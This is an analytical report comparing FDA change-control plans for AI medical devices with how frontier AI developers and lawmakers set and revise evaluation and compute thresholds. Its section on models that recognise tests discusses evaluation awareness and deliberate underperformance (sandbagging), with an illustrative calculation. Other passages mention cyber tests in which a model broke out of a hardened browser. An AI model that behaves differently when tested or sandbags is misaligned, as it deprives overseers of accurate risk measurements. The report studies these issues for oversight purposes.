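The protocol should commit the manufacturer to recording any failed test and not releasing the change. The manufacturer may test again if it investigates and finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This exception is reasonable because a test can fail for reasons such as a damaged data file, but it also gives the manufacturer an incentive to blame a failure on an unrelated cause.

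A manufacturer that still wants to release the failed version will probably need a new submission. If it releases the version without one, the device is generally considered adulterated and misbranded under the law, and FDA can seek to seize it or stop its sale.

FDA's examples use letters instead of numbers for the pass marks, so the following version of its feeding tube software example uses invented figures. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the software flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it leaves unflagged. The manufacturer tests each version of the software on 500 X-rays with a misplaced tube and 1,000 with a correctly placed one.

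The plan requires at least 85 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity. To allow for chance, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval (in brackets in the table) must meet these minimums.

| Version | Misplaced tubes flagged | Sensitivity | Correct tubes left unflagged | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 450 of 500 | 90.0% (87.1%) | 850 of 1,000 | 85.0% (82.7%) | Authorised by FDA |
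| First retraining | 465 of 500 | 93.0% (90.4%) | 840 of 1,000 | 84.0% (81.6%) | Pass |
| Second retraining | 480 of 500 | 96.0% (93.9%) | 815 of 1,000 | 81.5% (79.0%) | Fail |

The second retrained version finds 15 more misplaced tubes than the first. Its measured specificity is above 80 percent, but the test is too small to rule out a true figure slightly below that. The manufacturer therefore can't release it under the plan, even if doctors would accept a few more false alarms to catch more misplaced tubes. The manufacturer can keep the first retrained version, try again or ask FDA to authorise the second.

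The first retraining passes even though its specificity is slightly lower than the original's, because the plan sets a minimum and doesn't require improvement on both measures. FDA's example plan for a device that assists with shoulder ultrasound scans is stricter and requires the new version to be significantly better on both.

### The Fibresolve update

One manufacturer, IMVARIA, has published the results of a real update to its product Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA authorised the first version in 2024. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compares that version with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The paper lists IMVARIA among its authors' affiliations.

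The manufacturer had to show that the second version had a sensitivity above 30 percent and a specificity above 80 percent, the same minimums as for the first. It also had to show that the second version was no more than ten percentage points worse than the first on either measure. The manufacturer ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

The new version identified 37 of the 83 and the old one identified 34, so sensitivity rose from 41.0 to 44.6 percent. Specificity rose from 86.6 to 88.0 percent. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, as the researchers acknowledge. But the results show fairly clearly that the update did not make the device much worse, which is all the plan required.

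To meet the 30 percent floor, a version has to identify about 40 percent of patients. It needs at least 33 of the 83 to show, at the usual 5 percent significance level, that its true rate is above 30 percent. The original identified only one patient more than this minimum.

A device can meet an overall floor and still perform poorly in one group. Among patients whose lung capacity was close to normal, both versions detected only 11.8 percent of cases. These patients probably have the most to gain from an early diagnosis, but the plan allowed the manufacturer to release an update that did not improve detection for them.

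Fibresolve uses its original model when a patient's lung capacity measurement is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300 patients. This is a sensible precaution, since FDA has already reviewed that model.

### How many manufacturers use plans

Few manufacturers seem to use PCCPs. Patryk Dabek and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* that most manufacturers of AI-enabled devices were not using them, and called this a "missed opportunity" (reported in Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). Brendan O'Leary, a consultant and former FDA official, had earlier found roughly three dozen authorisations with a plan in FDA's public databases (reported in Citeline's *Next 510(k) Third Party Review?*).

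By June 2026 FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, according to a Congressional Research Service figure quoted by IntuitionLabs. O'Leary's count of three dozen devices with plans would be about 2.5 percent of that total. The current share is probably higher because the count is older, but it would have to rise a great deal for plans to be common.

This is partly because many of these devices came to market before Congress passed section 515C. A manufacturer can add a plan to an existing device only by making a new submission, which is hardly worthwhile unless the manufacturer expects several significant changes. It also has to know what those changes will be, so a company that can't predict how its model will develop may prefer to submit each change when it is ready.

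Supporters expect plans to become more important as devices change more often. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, argues that without well-designed plans, repeated reviews could delay useful improvements to surgical AI. This prediction is plausible, but Citeline reported that outsiders had little information about whether plans were saving as much time as FDA and manufacturers hoped.

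Outsiders also have limited information about what the plans contain. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025), a paper on principles for such plans, says manufacturers must give regulators and users detailed information about the parts of a device that may change. FDA only recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the test methods and the performance each change must achieve, and manufacturers can leave out trade secrets. A hospital may therefore know that a device has a plan but not how low the device's accuracy could fall before the manufacturer had to stop an update.

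FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan but not the result of each update. The manufacturer runs the test, decides whether the new version has passed and keeps the records. FDA relies on its quality system rules to make this work trustworthy, and it must refuse a plan for a device in the premarket approval process if the manufacturer's methods or facilities break those rules. For a 510(k) device, it can refuse on these grounds only if the violation is likely to create a serious health risk. Publishing the pass marks and results of each update would let doctors and researchers check the manufacturer's work at little cost to FDA.

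### Pass marks that become too low

FDA and the manufacturer set the pass marks based on what they know when they agree on the plan. If competing devices improve or doctors find a better way to diagnose the disease, a result that was respectable in 2024 may be poor by 2030, but the manufacturer can still release an update that only achieves that result.

The guidance partly addresses this problem. The manufacturer should compare each new version with the original, so it can't let performance fall far even if the required minimum is low. It should also monitor the device in use and keep its data relevant as patients and medical practice change. But none of this requires it to keep up with better devices, and the guidance sets no end date for plans.

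This probably does little harm while a device is still better than the alternatives. A doctor can also choose a competing product if the two manufacturers publish comparable results. The larger risk is that the original test missed something important, in which case every later update could pass the same flawed test.

### Reused test sets

A test set loses some of its value each time a manufacturer uses it. Developers learn which kinds of cases their model got wrong and can adjust the next version for them, even if they never train on the test cases. They can also try many versions until one passes by luck.

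In the feeding tube example, a model whose true specificity was exactly at the floor would have about a 2.5 percent chance of passing the specificity part of the test. If the manufacturer tried 20 such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about 40 percent. The models would be tested on the same X-rays, so their results would not be independent and the real chance would be lower, though still well above 2.5 percent.

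FDA asks manufacturers that plan to reuse a test set how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. The agency doesn't limit how many times the set can be used or require new cases after a certain number of uses.

There are good reasons to allow some reuse. When two versions read the same scans, differences between patients can't explain a difference in the results, so the manufacturer can detect smaller changes. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also point out that reuse is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for each revision, but they list the lack of an independent test as a limitation of their study.

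Their test set was also getting old. The scans came from registries and trials that collected data between 2005 and 2018, so the newest were about eight years old when the results appeared. A manufacturer could reduce both problems by adding recent cases for each update and running the old and new versions on all of them. An outside organisation could also hold the test set and tell the manufacturer only whether a version passed.

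### Small changes that add up

If a plan let each version be up to two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, five updates could lower a device's sensitivity from 90 percent to 80 percent, although no single drop would look serious.

FDA addresses this decline better than it does reused tests. Comparing each new version with the original would stop the decline at 88 percent if the same two-point margin applied. The impact assessment also has to consider the combined effect of all planned changes before FDA authorises any of them.

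The protection is weaker over several rounds of authorisation. When a manufacturer seeks authorisation for a change outside its plan, it summarises for FDA the updates it has already made. FDA reviews the device's current performance but does not intend to reconsider whether those updates were adequate. The newly authorised version then presumably becomes the starting point for the next plan. FDA could prevent a slow decline in performance by also comparing each new version with the first one it authorised.

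Changes outside the device can also matter. Sara Gerke and colleagues argued in a 2020 article in *NPJ Digital Medicine*, which FDA cites, that regulators should assess the whole system in which doctors use an AI product. A more sensitive model may not help patients if doctors ignore its extra alarms. FDA asks manufacturers whether testing a new version on stored cases is enough or whether the tests need people to use it, and lets them propose an answer for each device.

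### What a plan does not update

A PCCP lets a manufacturer update a product, but it does not update the requirements the product must meet. IMVARIA could add a new type of model and three new inputs to Fibresolve without a new submission, but the device still had to meet the minimums set for the original version.

A plan can even make it harder to improve a test. In FDA's ventilator example, the manufacturer needed a new submission because it used a different reference standard, and it would have needed one even if the new standard were better. FDA has good reason to be strict, since a manufacturer that could change the test freely could choose one its product would pass. As a result, though, a manufacturer can replace its model much more easily than it can change how it tests the model.

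Improvements made under a plan also do not immediately raise the standard for other companies. Under section 515C, a competitor that uses the device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. If the feeding tube software had improved from 90 to 93 percent sensitivity, the competitor would still compare its product with the 90 percent version. The improved version can become a predicate only after FDA clears it in a later submission. This prevents a version that FDA has never reviewed from becoming the basis for other clearances, but it also keeps the old level of performance as the standard for comparison for longer.

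Somebody therefore has to revisit the requirement separately. The manufacturer can propose a stricter plan, but has little reason to do so if its updates already pass. If each plan expired, as NIST's certificates for cryptographic modules do after five years, the manufacturer would have to justify its pass marks again. But this would also bring back some of the paperwork that plans are supposed to remove, which could put off even more manufacturers. It would take less paperwork to have manufacturers compare their pass marks with the performance of current devices every few years and send the comparison to FDA, which could then ask for a new plan if the gap was large.

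## How frontier AI evaluation thresholds are set and how they have gone out of date

A medical device manufacturer with a predetermined change control plan knows the test and pass mark for each update before starting work on it. Frontier AI developers also publish thresholds in advance, but they mostly describe them in words and decide later which tests and scores would show that a model has reached one. In 2025 and 2026, models improved so quickly that developers repeatedly found their tests could no longer show whether a model had reached a threshold.

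### From a feared harm to a decision

To set a capability threshold, a developer starts with a harm it wants to prevent and describes the ability a model would need to cause that harm. It then chooses tests as proxies for that ability and decides which results call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI followed these steps for GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026.

The harm in that case was serious cyberattacks on essential systems. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model's cyber ability is Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

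Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Because a model may have seen the answers to a public benchmark during training, OpenAI also built a test from serious flaws that had only recently become public. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test. In separate expert-led tests, it broke out of the protected area of a hardened web browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

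OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It then strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions before releasing the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

### How each step can fail

A description of a dangerous ability covers only the ways of causing harm that its writers thought of. A model that exploited well-known flaws in badly maintained hospital computers could do great damage without meeting OpenAI's definition of Critical. This is partly why OpenAI also has a lower level, High.

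The description also has to be precise enough to test. OpenAI's definition does not specify how many systems count as "many". The expert tests that Campus Technology describes involved one browser and one operating system, so a company reluctant to strengthen its safeguards could have argued that Astra did not meet the definition. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, though the wording did not require it.

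A perfect score on a test doesn't show how much more the model can do, and a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Poor testing conditions matter most for rule-out tests, which developers use to show that a model is below a threshold.

Finally, the company that runs the test usually decides what the result means. Anthropic had fair grounds for calling Mythos 5.1's result on the saturated manipulation test inconclusive. But a high score was the only warning the test could produce, and because Anthropic called it inconclusive, it did not lead to a finding that the model had reached the threshold.

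### When tests could no longer rule a threshold out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, although it had not confirmed this. The precaution was sensible, since waiting for proof would have meant releasing a possibly dangerous model with weaker protections.

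Anthropic faced a similar problem. In February 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of its automated tests for the AI research and development (AI R&D) threshold. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff instead. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. A survey is quick and draws on people who know the work, but these respondents worked for the company whose model they were judging. The sample was also small. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random, it could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that no more than about 17 percent of its researchers disagreed.

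Outside evaluators also ran out of hard tests. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, evaluates some of Anthropic's models before release. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not put an upper limit on its ability. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement partly on past trends, a small amount of information from Anthropic, and the model's mistakes on an open-ended research task.

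By September METR depended much more on Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and scores that Anthropic supplied for 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests of its own. For Claude Opus 5.5, it had access for 10 business days and used five tasks. METR (2026) said it was not trying to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any specific threshold.

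Broader access to a company's internal information can make up for weak tests, but the public then has less evidence to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that it had relied on redacted material.

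### Thresholds that rest on judgement

By then Anthropic had revised its AI R&D threshold. In July it judged Claude Opus 5 by whether the model came close to substituting for its research staff. In September, for Opus 5.5, Anthropic also considered whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and reported that its internal measures did not show one.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's October assessment put the acceleration at about 1.9 times, and possibly as high as three times. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on such documents, disputes that decision. His objection has some force, because an estimate so close to two, with a range that extends well above it, can't show that Anthropic is below the threshold, though it doesn't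 show that Anthropic is above it either. Measuring the acceleration means estimating how fast the company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. In September, before it finished the broader assessment, METR (2026) had judged that Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI R&D, though it was uncertain.

Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, CB-2, depends on expert judgement in a different way. Teams worked with Mythos 5.2 for up to 16 hours on one of two scenarios, one of which involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Mowshowitz quotes the main results:

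- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5 less than two months earlier.
- In the two scenarios, 13 of 16 and 14 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it.
- No report by any team to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often overestimated how new an idea was and cited research of little relevance.

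Anthropic concluded that the model was below CB-2, and Mowshowitz agrees. The feasibility scores are good evidence for that, since saving time on an unworkable plan does not produce a weapon. But he points out that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, the company can accept a series of modest increases that each look unimportant compared with the last model. The FDA reduces the same problem with device updates by having manufacturers compare each version with the original.

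### METR's time horizons

METR's best-known measurement expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. METR pays skilled people to attempt software tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the tasks, usually six times each, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

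where t is the human time, h is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and k measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success. If h is 12 hours and k is 1, the model's 80 percent horizon is three hours. If k is 0.5, it is only 45 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon does not mean a model can do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Task lengths are also based on how long people new to the project take, which is longer than an employee who already knows the code would need.

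The method becomes unreliable when a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks. The task length at which its success rate falls to 50 percent is then close to or beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so a few tasks largely determine the estimate. To try to keep ahead of newer models, METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already called the larger suite "nearly saturated".

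Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low. The choice of curve added uncertainty, as METR (2026) found that reasonable alternatives could lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and double the 80 percent horizons. On 8 May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

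*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's updated measurements. The new suite has much longer tasks and some that require more judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons (the length of tasks models can finish) are doubling about every 3.6 months.

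Models did much worse on the tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two that scored highest on its benchmark index.

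*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that, at 80 percent success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ and Naam had to estimate METR's figures from another index. Still, a developer should not assume that a model with a 40-hour time horizon can do a researcher's job for a week. Time horizons are more useful for tracking how fast models are improving.

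### How long a test lasts

The doubling time gives a simple estimate of how long a new test will remain useful. Suppose that the best model is now at level M and that its level doubles every D months. After t months the best model will be at M × 2^(t/D). The test stops being useful when this reaches C, the highest level it can measure. Solving for t gives

t = D × log₂(C/M).

The formula can be checked against METR's old suite. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and the suite was reliable up to about 16 hours. With a doubling time of four months, the suite would have lasted 4 × log₂(16/5), or 6.7 months, until mid-June 2026. METR posted its warning about five weeks before that. But from 2019 through 2025, horizons had doubled about every six and a half months, and a planner who used that rate would have expected the suite to last until late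 October.

The next table uses a current level of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. The ceilings are illustrative.

| Highest level the test can measure | Multiple of current level | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 4 | 7 months |
| 500 hours (about three working months) | 12.5 | 13 months |
| 2,000 hours (about a working year) | 50 | 20 months |

Doubling the ceiling adds only 3.6 months, however high it already is. It also roughly doubles the hours needed to time people on the longest tasks. Three people each attempting 20 tasks of 160 hours would need 9,600 hours in total, and tasks twice as long would take 19,200.

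The formula assumes a constant doubling time, which is doubtful. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers tasks that models must do without writing out their reasoning. Forecasters using data up to April 2026 had expected models to reach a horizon of about 30 minutes on such tasks by the end of the decade. In September, Astra's horizon was probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, and Astra had nearly saturated that task suite as well.

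Errors in the estimate of the current level matter less. If the true level is twice the estimate, the test will expire one doubling time (3.6 months) earlier. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that uncertainty about human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but the doubling time by less than 10 percent. An error that affected all the human times equally would mostly cancel out, because the formula uses the ratio of C to M.

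The ceiling in the formula must also be the longest task length that the suite can measure reliably. No task in METR's old suite was longer than 30 hours, but its measurements became unreliable at about half that. A developer may also have an unreleased model well beyond the best public one, so a test can be outdated for internal models before it is for public ones.

If a rule-out test's ceiling is lower than the threshold, the test can't show whether models that pass the ceiling are still below the threshold. Suppose a threshold corresponds to 120 hours of human work and the test is reliable up to 16 hours. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, models would take 3.6 × log₂(120/16), or about ten and a half months, to get from the ceiling to the threshold. Developers would have to rely on surveys, interviews and other judgements throughout that time.

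### Models that recognise tests

Longer and harder tasks don't help if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal activity also seemed largely to distinguish tests from real use, but Anthropic had seen only modest effects on behaviour. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

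In January 2026, Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 but gave no formal assessment. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments.

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 1 percent of cases when it detects a test and in 10 percent when it does not. If it detects 80 percent of tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 percent. The rate in real use would be 10 percent, more than three times as high. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the real rate.

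Tests of ability also depend on the model trying. A model that deliberately did badly could appear far below a threshold it had crossed. Anthropic's findings on Sonnet 5 do not suggest that this is common, but testers can't rule it out just by reading what the model writes, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The lifetime formula wouldn't reveal this either, because the scores may be well below the ceiling.

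### Compute thresholds

Compute thresholds avoid these difficulties because they are based on the number of operations used in training, not on tests of the finished model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. For a standard language model, engineers estimate the total by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the model's weights) and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁵ operations.

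A fixed threshold for training compute covers more models each year as developers buy more computing power. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how much computing power will be available for training and divides it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ training operations by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 will exceed 10²⁶. Both ranges are 90 percent confidence intervals.

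They also examined thresholds set relative to the computation used to train the largest model. A rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of that computation would cover a roughly stable number of new models, about 15 a year, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. However, a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what its competitors trained. The models just below the threshold would also become more capable every year.

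Efficiency gains cause the opposite problem by letting developers reach the same ability with less computation. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the computation needed falls by a factor of about 23 in three years. Matching a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would then take about 4.4 × 10²³, far below the threshold.

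A regulator can't correct both problems by changing the threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ would roughly halve the forecast number of models it covers, but would exempt more of the smaller models that efficiency gains have made capable. Lowering it would cover more of those smaller models, but would also increase the total number covered.

Work done after the main training run further weakens the link between training compute and capability. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, and a threshold may leave out that compute if it counts only the first stage of training. They can also let a model reason for longer before it answers, which can greatly improve its performance on hard problems without adding to its training compute.

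The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they were only meant to be a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny, but not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Developers plan their computing budgets before training begins, so they can tell a regulator in advance that a model will exceed the threshold, whereas capability tests can't be run until there is a model to test. A model's behaviour also can't change the number of operations used to train it.

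This is a good defence of a filter that catches too many models, since evaluators can clear the harmless ones with modest effort. The defence is weaker for models below the threshold. If only models above it are tested, a capable model trained with little computation may never receive the evaluation that would show it was dangerous.

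## Update clauses in AI laws and developers' safety frameworks

Compute thresholds start to cover the wrong models as training methods improve, and models can saturate a capability test within months, so someone needs the power to change both the thresholds and the tests. The European Commission can amend the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act without a new law. California and New York set their thresholds in statutes, which only their legislatures can amend. AI companies can change their own thresholds at any time, and Anthropic published nine versions of its safety policy in less than three years.

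### The EU's power to amend its threshold

*Article 51* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires the Commission to change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations when necessary to keep it in line with the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law without reopening the whole law. Because the Commission decides when an update is necessary, it would be hard to prove that it had neglected this duty.

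Article 97 of the Act sets the procedure. The Commission consults experts from the member states and normally publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. After it adopts the change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The change takes effect if neither objects. Even an uncontroversial change would therefore probably take about six months from the first draft. If the length of task that AI models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it would roughly triple in that time.

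The Commission has been slow to use this power. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. Tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months. Bertuzzi describes a conflict between keeping up with the market and keeping the law predictable for companies.

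The procedure is probably not the main obstacle. The Commission proposed a broader set of changes to the AI Act in November 2025, and the EU's legislators adopted them on 8 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Even the full legislative process took less than eight months. A delegated act saves little time if the Commission can't decide what the new figure should be.

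The Commission can also designate individual models below the threshold as systemic risks, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that its model poses no such risk. These exceptions make an outdated threshold less harmful, but the Commission can't designate a small, capable model it doesn't know about.

### The Code of Practice

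The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. Its safety chapter requires signatories to use evaluation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" rather than listing particular tests, so the requirement rises as methods improve, without being amended. But a developer and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art is, especially when the developer has built the best tests itself.

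Signatories must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to think a framework no longer works. They record each change and the reasons for it, and send the new version to the Commission's AI Office within five business days. They do not need the AI Office's approval before making a change. The Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate revisions of the Code itself "as appropriate", but sets no date.

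### Figures in state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must count the operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the main training run, which avoids one weakness of older compute thresholds.

Only the legislature can change these figures. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover its model, and whether outsiders could verify this. The legislature can ignore the recommendations. If it acted on the first report during 2027, the new figure would normally take effect in January 2028. A yearly review is better than none,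 but it may change as little as the US highway safety agency's studies of its old rules did.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also covers developers with revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The version legislators passed in June 2025 instead covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computation. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Legislators can thus change a threshold fairly easily while a bill is under negotiation, but afterwards they need a new bill.

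Illinois adopted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Auditors may find that a threshold in the law is out of date, but they cannot change it.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can amend its framework at any time without the state's approval, but must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. California therefore enforces thresholds that each developer wrote for itself.

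The duty to justify changes may cover less than it appears to, because companies can keep their legal commitments separate from their voluntary policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company complies with laws, and explains that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) likewise leaves SB 53's definitions to separate compliance documents. A company that changed only its voluntary policy could argue that SB 53 did not require it to justify the change.

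### The federal threshold that lasted 15 months

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. Both thresholds applied only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting, which it was to update regularly.

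In September 2024 the department proposed a reporting rule that kept the threshold at 10²⁶. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so it never used its power to update the threshold. Executive orders are easy to issue and revoke. California's threshold is harder to update, but it stays in force when a new governor takes office.

### Revisions of the three company frameworks

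Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks before any of these state laws existed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says such frameworks provided a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The companies call their frameworks living documents. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found an update policy in 12 developers' frameworks but conditions for halting development in only eight.

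The table lists every numbered version of the three frameworks. The last column is a rough judgement, since one revision can tighten some parts of a framework and loosen others.

| Date | Version | Main change | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic 1.0 | First version | – |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI beta | First version, with four risk levels from Low to Critical | – |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind 1.0 | First version | – |
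| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | New threshold for AI research; ability to replicate autonomously no longer triggers stronger safeguards | Mixed |
| 4 February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | Adds deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims | Tighter |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split into two levels | Tighter |
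| 15 April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Only High and Critical levels remain; persuasion dropped | Mostly looser |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | Security standard no longer covers any sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 22 September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | New threshold for harmful manipulation; other definitions narrowed to the most serious threats | Mostly tighter |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Full rewrite that separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry | Mostly looser |
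| 2 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | Clearer definition of the AI research threshold | Disputable |
| 17 April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | New levels that require action before a model becomes critical; stronger security against misuse | Tighter |
| 29 April 2026 | Anthropic 3.2 | More outside review of risk reports | Tighter |
| 26 May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
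| 8 July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Revised AI research threshold | Looser |

Anthropic's chief executive proposes changes to the policy together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects most of the board. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, with a list of changes. As of 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current.

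Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. The 2023 version made OpenAI's Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded this team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

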